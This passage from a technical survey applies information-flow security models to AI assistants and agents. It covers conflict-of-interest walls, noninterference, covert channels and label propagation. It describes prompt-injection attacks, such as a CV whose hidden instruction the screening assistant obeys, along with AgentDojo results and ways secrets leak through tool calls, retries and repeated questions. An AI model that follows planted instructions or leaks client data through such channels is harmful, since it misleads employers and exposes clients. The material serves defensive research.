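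They also pointed out that an analyst who can write to Bank A's file loses that ability on opening Oil Company A's, which the 1989 paper leaves implicit. The original model enforces this by checking the rule again at every write, and each write must finish before the analyst reads from another dataset. Capozucca and colleagues instead add a second matrix, W, which lists current write permissions. When an analyst asks to read a second client's data, the system can refuse the read, or allow it and delete the conflicting entries from W. They suggest warning the analyst first, since some would rather keep the ability to write.

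The check matters because Brewer and Nash never defined information flow for T4. Their proof starts with all direct and indirect flows and removes the pairs that the write rule forbids, which assumes that no chain of permitted steps can produce a forbidden flow. Capozucca and colleagues supplied a definition based on Kessler's and proved the theorem by induction along the chain. They used {log}, an automated solver for set theory, for T1 to T3 and combined it with the proof assistant Coq for T4. The solver also rejected a version of the read operation that left old write permissions in place.

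T4 covers only flows from one object to another. Capozucca and colleagues did not prove that information from two competitors can never reach the same analyst indirectly, and left that proof for later work. T2 and T4 together suggest that it is true, because an analyst reads at most one dataset per class and no competitor's unsanitized data can have entered that dataset.

### Information barriers in agent designs

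No published agent design appears to implement conflict-of-interest classes as Brewer and Nash defined them, though a few come close. Metere considered the model for enclawed but judged it specific to finance, and wrote that compartments would make it easy to add. Fixed compartments have the same problem as User-A's list, because they either assign the clients in advance or let someone read both banks. To implement the model, enclawed would also need a record of past reads and a join that blocks combinations of competitors.

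The closest rule is in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments. It proposes a policy engine outside the agents that keeps a shared ledger of who has accessed which data. If an agent has accessed one side of a named information barrier and proposes an action involving the other side, the policy returns a violation score of 1. If the firm defined a barrier for every pair of competitors, it could express both Lin's relation and Brewer and Nash's classes.

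The ledger has to cover all agents because they can delegate work. In the paper's example, an advisory agent at a financial institution reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to a trading agent across the barrier. The reply may give the advisory agent information from both sides, although neither agent has broken a rule on its own.

A score of 1 may not stop the action, since the organisation decides how to respond to scores. The ledger also records agents rather than employees, so someone with two agents could send one to each side of the barrier and read both answers.

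*Data Flow Control* (2026) describes a looser rule that lets a financial analyst read advisory data and trading data separately but not combine them. A computer can enforce this rule on programs that start with nothing in memory, but not on a person who remembers both kinds of data. This difference matters when deciding what should count as a subject in an AI assistant.

### The subject in the firm's assistant

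The application to the advisory firm has to be derived from the 1989 and 1992 rules. The first decision is whether the system should keep the access history of the model, the employee, the conversation or the assistant's memory.

Suppose the firm treats the shared assistant as a single subject with one history because the same model answers everyone. The table compares this with giving each client engagement its own session and keeping a history for each employee. The requests arrive in the order shown.

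| Request | One history for the whole assistant | One session per engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens Bank A's file | allowed | allowed |
| Ana saves a note in Bank A's file | allowed | allowed |
| Ben opens Oil Company A's file | allowed | allowed |
| Ben saves a note in Oil Company A's file | refused | allowed |
| Ana saves another note in Bank A's file | refused | allowed |
| Carla opens Bank B's file | refused | allowed |
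| Ana starts a new session and asks for Bank B's file | refused | refused |

If all users share one access history, the assistant can no longer write once it has served two clients. Ana cannot save her second note because Ben has opened a file about an oil company. The assistant can also never work for Bank B. These restrictions protect no one, because Ana's conversation does not reach Carla through the model. The exception is a model that the firm has trained on client files, since that model itself contains client data.

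Keeping a history only for the session is too permissive. Ana could read Bank A's file in one conversation and Bank B's in the next, and neither conversation's history would show a conflict. Brewer and Nash anticipated this problem and warned against defining a subject as a user paired with a process, because a user could then access two competitors' data by using two processes.

The firm therefore needs to apply the read rule to the employee and the write rule to the session, as Sandhu does. Ana's own label rises as she takes on clients, and each session has a fixed label at or below hers. Her Bank A session can read and write Bank A's files, and her Oil Company A session can read and write Oil Company A's files. The last row of the table shows why her own label is still necessary.

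Pereyra (2026), in *Agents and Ethical Walls*, presents a similar design for law firms, which use the same kind of barrier between conflicting cases. Pereyra writes for Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, and describes the company's approach without reporting tests. Each client matter (a single case or deal) is a hard boundary for every agent, document and conversation. An agent must skip any document that it cannot confirm belongs to the matter. Pereyra argues that an agent breaches a wall as soon as it opens a document behind it, even if the lawyer never sees the result.

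In Sandhu's model, Jane's label rises only when she asks for it, but an assistant with a broad search tool could raise its user's label without the user asking. Suppose Dev, who has no clients yet, asks how banks are pricing their loans, and the search returns a page from Bank B's file. If this counts as Dev reading the file, he can never work for Bank A. The firm should have employees choose the engagement before the session starts, and limit the search to that client's files and public documents.

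Starting a new session is easy, so T3 no longer limits how many clients the assistant can serve. T3 still applies to the people who read the assistant's answers, so a firm with two competing banks as clients needs two analysts, however many sessions it runs.

Neither version of the rules allows the analyst's original request, a briefing drawn from all three clients. Ana can get a briefing on Bank A and Oil Company A if she opens a session labelled for both. She can read the result on her screen and store it under the same label, but the session cannot copy it into either client's own file. As under Bell–LaPadula, the model's choice of words does not affect the checks.

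### Shared memory between separate sessions

Suppose Ana's Bank A session saves a note that the bank will stop lending to shale producers in March. If every session loads the same memory, Carla's Bank B session starts with that note in its context. Carla has never opened an object in Bank A's dataset, so her row in N shows no conflict and every check passes. Bank A's information reaches her despite the separate sessions because the system treated the memory as part of the assistant and not as an object.

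Treating the memory as an object gives the firm two options. It can make the shared memory public, so that every session may read it but a session that has opened client files may not write to it. If the firm wants sessions to save what they learn about clients, it needs a separate memory for each engagement. In Sandhu's version, a session covering two compatible clients could also have its own memory, labelled with both clients' names.

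Current products usually tie memory to the user's account. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude both do this and keep one user's memories from other users. That would stop Carla from loading Ana's note, but Ana has two clients. Her Oil Company A session could load the note about Bank A and write it into the oil company's file. Carla, who advises that company as well as Bank B, could then read it there. The write rule exists to prevent this leak. Mem0, a memory service for agents, also files notes by agent, session and application. The firm could use one of these identifiers for the engagement, as long as the software, not the model, sets it.

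Sessions can also share information without saving any notes. A model's *KV cache* stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the model does not have to recompute them. *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026) examines what happens when clients with conflicting goals take turns using the same cache. Both clients' goals remain available to the model when it later makes a decision for either client, and nothing in the way the model runs keeps those goals separate. Each engagement therefore needs its own cache as well as its own conversation and notes.

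In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) split up the shared memory of OpenClaw, where one personal assistant serves several people and loads the same memory into every conversation. Health details from a private chat could therefore surface when the owner's manager asked about scheduling. They replaced the assistant with four agents, one each for the owner, the manager, the project team and an outside client. The agents share no files and can communicate only through a tool that a reference monitor checks.

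The monitor allows questions in four of the twelve possible directions between agents, and it also inspects the answers. When the manager's agent asked whether the owner was free that week, the first draft of the reply mentioned medical appointments. The monitor rejected it, and the second draft gave only times. Fixed rules determine which agent may question which, but a language model checks whether an answer reveals too much, and it can miss a cleverly worded disclosure.

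Under Brewer–Nash, the advisory firm could not let its client sessions question each other in this way. An answer from the Bank A session would count as a read of Bank A's data, so the Oil Company A session that received it could no longer write to Oil Company A's file.

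## Noninterference and the weaker guarantees used in practice

Bell–LaPadula and Brewer–Nash restrict which accesses a program may make, but they don't define what an outsider must be unable to learn, so System Z could obey every rule and still make its secrets public. *Noninterference* requires that if two runs of a system differ only in their secrets, anyone without clearance for those secrets sees the same thing in both.

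### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treat a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Let w be the sequence of all commands so far, and out(w, u) what user u sees afterwards. Write w∖G for the sequence that remains after deleting every command from a group of users G. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

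out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

Let G be Bank A's team and let H contain only Carla, who advises Bank B. Suppose the team revises the loan file, and Carla then asks the assistant for a market note. She must get the same note she would have got if the team had never used the system. The condition covers the existence of files as well as their contents, so if the team creates a new file, the system must still report to Carla that no such file exists.

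System Z fails this test because the visitor's request makes the loan file public, so what the visitor reads next depends on what the team wrote.

The definition implies that if two runs differ only in G's commands, Carla's output is the same in both. Deleting G's commands from both runs leaves the same sequence, and Carla's output in each run must equal her output for that sequence. For a single program, the condition is that changing the secret input never changes the public output.

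Goguen and Meseguer also rejected trusted subjects of the kind Bell had allowed. They thought it needlessly dangerous to let part of a system act without restriction, and wanted the policy to describe each exception precisely. Their definition does not cover secrets that a user infers from permitted information.

### Copying, branching and covert channels

Nine years earlier, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give data to somebody else's program and be sure that the program would not pass the data to the program's owner. Calculation errors show up in a program's results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem and listed ways a program could get around the usual access checks.

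The first item on the list is memory. A program that stores its inputs can return them when its owner later calls it, so Lampson required a confined program to retain nothing between calls. A program can also write its inputs to a file its owner can read, or send them to the owner in a message.

A program can also leak data by encoding it in the amount of the bill for the service, which the owner has to see. Language-model providers commonly charge by the token, so an invoice can reveal how long the answers were. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the processor or disk while another program measures how much the machine slows down. Lampson called such routes covert channels. They are noisy, but with a suitable code a program can send a message reliably through any effect on the machine, however small. Blocking these channels may mean slowing the program down or generating pointless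 disk activity. To reduce this overhead, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

Information can also leak through ordinary variables without any copying. In an *explicit flow*, an operation transfers data, as when `b := a` copies a into b. In an *implicit flow*, a secret determines whether an operation happens. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give this example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

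`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

The program assigns only constants to y, yet y equals x at the end. If x is 1, the unchanged value of y reveals this. An agent creates the same kind of flow if it reads Bank A's loan file and books a meeting in a shared calendar only when a default looks likely, even if the calendar entry contains no words from the file.

### The assignment that never runs

A tracker that attaches labels at run time can easily miss implicit flows. Suppose it marks a variable as secret whenever the program changes that variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2010) traces a program that defeats this rule. In that program, the input x is secret and the constants are public.

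| Step | If x is false | If x is true |
|---|---|---|
| `y := true; z := true` | both public | both public |
| `if x then y := false` | skipped, y stays true and public | y becomes false and secret |
| `if y then z := false` | z becomes false and public | skipped, z stays true and public |
| `return z` | returns false, public | returns true, public |

The program returns an exact copy of x with a public label. In the left-hand column, the program never executes the assignment to y, so the tracker does not raise y's label, even though y now reveals something about x. In the right-hand column, y has the correct label, but the program skips the assignment to z, so the tracker does not raise z's label.

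The example goes back to J. S. Fenton's work in 1974. Fenton's machine gave the *program counter*, which marks the next instruction, its own label. When the program enters a branch, that label becomes the join of its old value and the condition's label, and it returns to the old value when the program leaves the branch. Denning reports Fenton's proof that this suffices when every variable has a fixed label. In that case, the machine refuses any assignment to a public variable inside a secret branch. The method can fail when variables' labels may change during the run. Bello and Bonelli, discussing the same attack, conclude that a tracker of this kind needs information beyond the run it monitors.

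One remedy is to examine the whole program before running it, including the branches it might not take. Denning and Denning had the compiler reject a program if a secret condition controlled any assignment to a public variable. No such check can be exact, because deciding whether information flows in `if f(x) halts then y := 0` would require deciding whether an arbitrary computation halts, which is impossible in general. A safe compiler must therefore reject some harmless programs. The check also requires a program to examine, so it can be applied to code that an agent writes but not to the model call itself.

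The other remedy is to stop the program whenever it would change a public variable inside a secret branch. Austin and Flanagan call this the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. It also stops programs that would have leaked nothing, such as one that changes y inside the branch and then returns a constant. They proposed a more permissive version that marks y as partially leaked and stops the program only if it later branches on y. Under either rule, an observer may learn something from whether the program stopped. Austin and Flanagan put this leak at one bit, or somewhat more if the program produces output as it runs.

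A Bell–LaPadula session with a fixed level avoids the problem because it doesn't examine the program's branches. Denning points out that if a process may read only from a and write only to b, any flow from a to b, explicit or implicit, has to pass through the level of the process.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this old mistake in CaMeL, an agent design in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. CaMeL blocks an email sent directly from a branch that depends on the user's bank balance. But it raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so the two-step trick produces a public variable that reveals whether the balance is above a threshold, and a second branch can then send the email. They also found a leak outside the interpreter, where ordinary untracked code starts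 another attempt when the policy blocks one. Each block can reveal a bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the entire secret.

### When the output is random

The definition needs a change for language models, because two runs with identical inputs may give different answers. Comparing single outputs would make even an assistant with no secrets fail. The comparison has to be between probabilities. For every observable output o and every pair of secrets s and s′,

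P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

Suppose the secret is one bit, which is 1 if Bank A is about to stop lending and 0 otherwise. Bank A's file is in the assistant's context, and Carla asks a yes-or-no question about the market. The assistant answers "yes" with probability 0.6 if the bit is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0. Either answer is possible in both cases, so no single answer proves what the bit is. Noninterference still fails, because the distribution of answers depends on the bit.

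To measure the leak, suppose that Carla starts with no idea whether the bit is 0 or 1. Her uncertainty about the next answer is one bit. Someone who knew the secret would still have an uncertainty of

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits

The difference, about 0.03 bits, is how much one answer reveals about the secret on average. If Carla guesses from one answer, she is right 60% of the time instead of 50%.

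If Carla asks the question in 101 fresh conversations and takes the majority answer, she will be right about 98% of the time. When the bit is 1, she can expect 60.6 yeses with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the 51 needed for a majority is roughly two standard deviations below the average. This is Lampson's noisy channel, with repetition as the error-correcting code. A limit on repeated questions would bound the leak, since ten answers reveal at most 0.3 bits in total, but the firm would have to enforce the limit across all of Carla's sessions and recognise rephrased versions of the question.

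### A language with labelled conversations

Garby and colleagues prove a form of probabilistic noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for building agents. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with operations for interacting with a model. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels on all the messages sent to the model. Like Fenton's machine, the language keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current instruction.

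A program can *send* a value to the model. This adds the value to the conversation and raises the conversation's label if necessary. The program can then *receive* a response, which the interpreter reads as code in the same language and runs under the conversation's label. If the conversation contains Bank A's secrets, every value the generated code computes, even a constant, carries at least Bank A's label.

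Two further operations manage the conversation. *Fork* saves the conversation, runs code that may add to it, and then restores the saved copy. *Clear* empties it. Together they let an assistant read Bank A's file in an empty side conversation and return with a summary. The summary carries Bank A's label, but the main conversation keeps its old label unless someone sends the summary into it. A programmer can therefore separate restricted text from the rest of the agent in a line or two of code, whereas other systems build the separation into their architecture.

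The language applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations. In one test, a program told the model to remember that x was false. Inside a branch that depended on a secret, it tried to tell the model that x was true, and it would later have asked for x publicly. The interpreter stopped at the second message because a decision based on a secret would have changed a public conversation. Without the rule, the model's memory of the conversation could have carried information about the secret, as the variable y does in Austin and Flanagan's program.

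A program can also test whether a value's label permits a flow, or stop if it does not. Programmers can put such checks inside the tools, so that an email function rejects any text that the recipient is not allowed to read.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is *termination-insensitive*, meaning that a secret may affect whether a run finishes. A run blocked by policy counts as unfinished. Garby and colleagues first tried requiring equal probabilities among the runs that do finish, but found that this was the wrong condition. For example, an assistant might pick "yes" or "no" with equal probability, without looking at the secret. It hangs if the secret is 0 and it picked "yes", and otherwise outputs its pick.

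| Outcome | Secret is 1 | Secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "no" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never finishes | 0 | 0.5 |

Among finished runs, the answers are evenly split in one case and always "no" in the other. Yet the secret affects only whether a run finishes, and the definition was meant to allow that leak.

The definition they settled on leaves out the last row and calls two distributions *compatible* if a third one covers both. If μ₀ and μ₁ give the probabilities of the finished outcomes in the two cases, there must be an ω with a total of at most 1 such that, for every outcome o,

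μ₀(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ₁(o) ≤ ω(o)

In the table, an ω of 0.5 for each answer covers both columns. The assistant that said "yes" with probability 0.6 or 0.4 fails because ω would have to be at least 0.6 for each answer, for a total of at least 1.2.

The theorem covers every program in the language and every observer level. If two starting points look the same to the observer, the distributions of what the observer can see at the end are compatible. For programs that always finish, the distributions are equal. Otherwise, their statistical distance is at most the average probability of not finishing. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over the finished outcomes. In the table, the distance and the average probability of not finishing are both 0.25.

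That tolerance allows leaks. Anyone who sees "yes" from the assistant in the table knows that the secret is 1. A program whose policy checks often fail for secret-dependent reasons can leak in the same way, and a scheduler that keeps restarting it from outside would recreate the loop that undermined CaMeL. Timing also remains a covert channel, because the observer in the theorem sees only values and conversations.

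### Why the model may behave in any way

The theorem does not assume that the model is honest, competent or resistant to prompt injection. The two kinds of conversation a program can have with the model show why.

If the observer is allowed to see a conversation, it contains the same text in both runs. The model computes its response from that text alone, so the probabilities of its responses are also the same. If the observer isn't allowed to see the conversation, its text may contain different secrets in the two runs, and the responses may differ completely. But each response runs as code under the conversation's label, so nothing it produces can reach a place the observer is allowed to see. The same restriction would apply to a model trained to leak, and the proof doesn't depend on how the interpreter converts responses into code.

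The proof uses a second, hypothetical way of running programs, which replaces any computation with a dummy value as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see. This hypothetical run uses no secrets, so it gives the same distribution ω for both starting points. Skipping secret computations can only make a program more likely to finish, so ω is at least as large as each of the two real distributions, which makes them compatible.

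The theorem assumes that the model's response depends only on the conversation the program sends. A provider that let one client's cached state influence another client's answers would violate this condition. The theorem also compares two runs of the same model, so it does not cover client files used to train the model. Garby and colleagues add that the author of the tools must label data sources correctly and keep the checks at the sinks. They also acknowledge that their formal model places all data sources inside the program instead of in outside services.

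### Endorsement, machine-checked proofs and a banking test

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text, for example, to pay an invoice that arrived as a file. LLMbda has an explicit endorsement operation, which raises a value's trust label. The worry is that an attacker could also use it to release secrets.

A second theorem rules this out by separating each label into integrity and confidentiality parts. For an observer defined only by confidentiality, the first theorem still holds whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. An unwise endorsement might send money to a thief, but it cannot make a secret value public. Garby and colleagues call this insulated noninterference. Swapping the two parts gives the corresponding result that declassification leaves integrity intact.

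They wrote both the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. Another theorem shows that the interpreter's outcomes have exactly the distribution the mathematics describes, provided the model's responses follow the assumed probabilities. The security theorems therefore apply to the program that runs the agent. In CaMeL, the Python code is in effect the only definition of how labels spread, and Garby and colleagues found more unexpected behavior in it. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into a string made the value trusted.

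An agent called Randori was built to test whether such strict tracking is usable, and was run on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks and prompt injections. Randori writes a plan as code and practises it on an artificial bank account, where all data is trustworthy. It can correct its errors there without untrusted text entering the conversation in which it writes the code. It runs the plan on the benchmark's account only after the plan is finished.

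The benchmark combines 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, for 144 pairs. Each pair was run three times with each of three models, and the agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. Both failures involved the same pair. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. When the researchers removed endorsement, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of this kind.

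The headline figure somewhat overstates the labels' contribution. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data was generally enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs are the harder test, and the agent resisted the attack in 421 of 423 runs. Even the easier group was not entirely safe without labels, as CaMeL with its policy checks switched off failed twice on a task that asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely. Its plan contained a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose which ones ran.

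The researchers also counted how many tasks each system completed when nobody attacked it, with three attempts at each of the 16 tasks:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Randori did about as well as CaMeL with its checks turned off and much better than CaMeL with them on. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Randori also enforced only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and some of its advantage came from endorsement; without endorsement, the MiMo figure fell from 31 to 26. The experiment shows that an agent can do useful work under these rules, but it tested resistance to planted instructions, so the evidence for secrecy comes from the proof.

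### Explicit secrecy and what tool calls reveal

Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*, for FIDES, an agent planner they built at Microsoft. Explicit secrecy restricts direct flows of data but does not cover what an observer might learn from the agent's decisions.

Explicit secrecy is defined for one fixed path through the agent's run. A function g combines the effects of all the tool calls on that path, taking the stored data before the calls and returning the data afterwards. Two stores d₁ and d₂ are equivalent if their public parts are the same. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if g(d₁) and g(d₂) are equivalent whenever d₁ and d₂ are. Noninterference instead compares the results of running the agent separately on each store, where it may take different paths.

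Denning and Denning's program, where y ends up equal to x, shows the difference. On one path g sets y to 0, and on the other it leaves y at 1, in both cases regardless of x. Each path passes the test separately, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy while revealing x completely.

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive. They argue that, in their setting, it would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool that may write public data after calling one that may read secrets. A Bell–LaPadula session with a floating level has the same drawback. Costa and colleagues consider explicit secrecy a practical compromise and note that TaintDroid, a system that tracked private data on Android phones, took the same approach.

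Their objection is strong for an agent with a single conversation. It is somewhat weaker if the agent can read the secret in a side conversation, as in LLMbda, because the main conversation can then keep making public calls that do not depend on the secret. If the task requires the public action to depend on the secret, noninterference forbids that action in either design, and someone has to authorise a release. Garby and colleagues prefer to make such exceptions visible in the program. They argue that when a system ignores implicit flows altogether, a reviewer looking at a run cannot tell an intended release from a leak.

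They also point out that Costa and colleagues state their guarantee for a deterministic model. This gap is fairly small, because a sampling model becomes deterministic once its random numbers are fixed in advance, and the same argument then applies to each set of random numbers. Ignoring the agent's decisions is a larger gap, because language models often base their decisions on the text they read.

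Suppose Carla can read the firm's activity log, which shows the tools the assistant called but not their arguments. After opening Bank A's file, the assistant searches the insolvency rules if a loan is in trouble and otherwise goes straight to the calendar. Carla can then tell from the log whether a loan is in trouble, though no text from the file has left its folder. If the assistant chooses freely among eight tools for five calls, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences, so the log can carry up to 15 bits, enough for a four-digit PIN. An assistant doing honest work would normally reveal much less. A planted instruction could make the assistant use the full capacity, which is one reason FIDES also tracks integrity. The time between calls and the length of network packets may reveal more, but Costa and colleagues do not model either.

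## Which label a model's output should carry

In a Bell–LaPadula session with a floating level, a model's output carries the join of the labels on everything the session has read. This conservative rule requires no knowledge of the model, but it also restricts the output because of documents that did not affect it. Researchers have proposed narrower rules that count only the inputs the model used, but they define "used" differently, so the rules provide different guarantees.

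### The join of every input

If a model call reads inputs labelled L₁ to Lₙ, the conservative rule gives the output the label

L = L₁ ⊔ L₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Lₙ

To see why this is safe, suppose Carla may read the output. Every input's label may flow to L, and L may flow to Carla, so she may read every input too. The model computed the output from those inputs, its fixed weights and some random numbers, so Carla could have produced the output herself by running the same model on documents she is allowed to open. This argument holds for any model.

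The join must also include the labels of saved notes and of the decisions that led to the call. *SPA* therefore adds the label of the current branch, as Fenton's machine does.

If only people who can read every source may read a model's output, the output's readership shrinks as sources are added, a problem called label creep. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each document is open to 80% of them, chosen independently for every document. The probability that an employee has access to all of ten documents is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so a summary of the ten would have about 107 permitted readers.

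| Documents in the context | Expected readers of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 800 |
| 2 | 640 |
| 5 | 328 |
| 10 | 107 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 30 | 1 |

The table understates the effect on an assistant's actions, because messages often have several recipients. One policy that Kolluri and colleagues use lets a tool send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The probability that three randomly chosen colleagues are all allowed to read a single document is 0.8³, or 51%. For the summary of ten documents, it is about 0.1%.

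Real reader lists are not independent. If all ten documents belong to the same team, the summary has the same readers as each document, but if two belong to teams with no common member, nobody can read it. Having the model read more documents never adds readers. *APPA* (2026) makes this rule explicit in an agent design that labels each run with a set of readers and a trust level. Reading can only tighten the label, until it is so strict that further reading no longer changes it.

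Gregory and colleagues tested different system designs in their simulator, varying the number and mix of agents and the connections between them. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but none prevented the loss entirely.

Joining only the labels of the documents the model drew on could recover some of the readers. If the model drew on only seven of the ten, about 210 readers would remain, nearly twice as many as when all ten labels are joined. But it is difficult to establish which seven the model used, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) still listed precise label arithmetic for language models as an open challenge.

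### Searching for a less restricted set of documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a less restricted set of documents that would have served nearly as well. The assistant answers from the full context C. Then, for each candidate label L′ below the join, the software keeps only the documents whose labels may flow to L′ and measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from them.

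The measure is *perplexity*. If the answer has k tokens and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(−1/k)

Perplexity equals 1 when the model assigns probability 1 to every token of the answer, and rises as the answer becomes less likely. The label L′ is acceptable if removing the other documents raises the perplexity by at most a chosen tolerance λ.

Suppose λ is 0.2, and the model gives the tokens of a briefing a geometric mean probability of 0.8 when it reads everything. The perplexity is then 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the mean falls to 0.7 without Bank A's file, the perplexity rises to 1.43, which is within the tolerance. If the mean falls to 0.5, the perplexity rises to 2, and the label does not change.

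The search starts at the full join and moves down the lattice, continuing only below labels that pass. If extra documents never made a good answer less likely, the search would find all the least restrictive acceptable labels. But irrelevant text can make a real model's answers worse, so the search sometimes misses one of these labels.

The security comes from the last step, in which the software picks an acceptable label, runs the model again on that label's documents alone, and returns only the new answer. The excluded documents are no longer in the context, so their text cannot enter the answer, even if one of them contained a prompt injection. If the search wrongly leaves out an important document, the answer gets worse but does not quote it.

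Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a 2023 family of models. In a set of invented personal records, each question came with 14 separately labelled documents, which allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The search found exactly the right label or labels for 86% of the questions. When the researchers instead asked the model which documents had mattered, the smaller version answered correctly for 2% of the questions and the larger version for 13%.

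News articles were harder. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the search found it for 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In about one in five cases where it relaxed a label, it left out a document that the reference answer needed. In a small test with tool-using assistants, it relaxed 17 to 19 of the 20 labels that could be relaxed, and the answers matched the reference answers about as well as before.

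The search requires extra model calls. With two labels, a single comparison may be enough, but if every document has its own label, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the search is unnecessary when the answer's destination is known in advance. The assistant can then retrieve only what that destination may receive, just as a Bell–LaPadula session can start at a fixed level.

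### What the choice of documents reveals

The second run protects the text of the answer but not the decision to release one, because the software makes that decision by comparing the smaller context with an answer based on the full context.

Suppose Carla asks whether Bank A will keep lending. The context contains the bank's public promise to continue and a restricted file that either confirms or contradicts it. If the two disagree, the assistant follows the file.

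| The restricted file | Answer from both documents | Likely from the statement alone? | What Carla receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirms the statement | "Yes" | yes | "Yes", written from the statement |
| contradicts the statement | "No" | no | a refusal, because the label stays restricted |

Carla learns what the file says from whether she gets an answer. The method's guarantee still holds, because the only text she can receive comes from a public document. Someone who can add public documents could exploit this by planting a guess about the secret and checking whether an answer comes back. If everyone can see the label on an answer, the choice among 16,384 labels could convey up to 14 bits of information.

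The leak resembles the one that termination-insensitive noninterference tolerates, in which a secret affects whether a run finishes. It grows with the number of questions, as with CaMeL's repeated attempts. *Secure multi-execution*, an older technique that Siddiqui and colleagues cite as related to theirs, avoids this leak. It runs the program once for every security level, replaces data above that level with dummy values, and gives each reader the output from their own level. Carla then gets "Yes" in both cases. She learns nothing about the file, but the firm may be giving her an answer it knows is wrong.

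*RTBAS* (2025) also keeps only the relevant parts of an agent's history. One of its two methods uses a language model to identify those parts. The other uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different places in its context. At each step, an attention *head* assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of what the model has computed for them. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, each with its own weights.

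In tests on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that would have broken the policy and reduced the agent's usefulness by less than 2%. It redacts the parts its screener did not select, so the policy holds whatever the screener selects. As with permissive propagation, a poor selection should make the agent's work worse without revealing the removed text. But if the screener has to read that text to decide whether to remove it, the decision can again depend on the secret.

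### Measuring the effect of small changes

A different approach keeps the original answer and measures how much each input affected it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with soft ones that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) give a precise measure of this kind, Geometric Information Flow, in *GIF*.

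A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. GIF considers adding a little random noise U to the embeddings of one passage and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. The model then draws its next token Y. GIF defines the flow from the passage as the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much the token reveals about the noise on average. The flow is zero if the noise has no effect on the token's probabilities.

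Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model. Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that responds to very small changes in the same way, and whose mutual information has a formula:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here τ is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The matrix M describes how strongly a change to the passage, in each possible direction, shifts the probabilities of the next token. The main theorem states that

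I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)

where o(τ) is an error that vanishes faster than τ as the noise shrinks. The researchers call this *local soundness*. The proof, which they checked in Lean, assumes that the model responds smoothly to changes near the actual prompt. In practice their software estimates a simpler quantity, the sum of M's diagonal entries, from a few random probes, so the bound then holds only with high probability.

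In one example, an assistant screens job applicants against the employer's criteria. A CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant complies. GIF correctly identifies the instruction as the main influence on the recommendation, assigning it 82 bits of flow, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the rest.

Štorek and colleagues tested how well such scores separate agent runs that broke a policy from runs that did not. For each tool call, they took the 50 input tokens with the highest scores and counted how many belonged to a planted instruction or to private data. They then computed the probability that a randomly chosen violation would rank above a randomly chosen harmless run, for which guessing gives 0.5. The averages over six models were:

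| Benchmark | GIF | RTBAS's attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (leaks of private data) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF is better in each case, though clearly weaker on private data than on injections. Because a high score may come from harmless data that the task needed, the researchers don't rely on scores alone. They highlight the highest-scoring passages and have a language model judge whether to allow the action. On the two injection benchmarks, the judging model used 63–73% fewer tokens when it saw only the top passage, with a little surrounding text, than when it read the whole run. Across all the tests, accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

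### Decisive documents with almost no local effect

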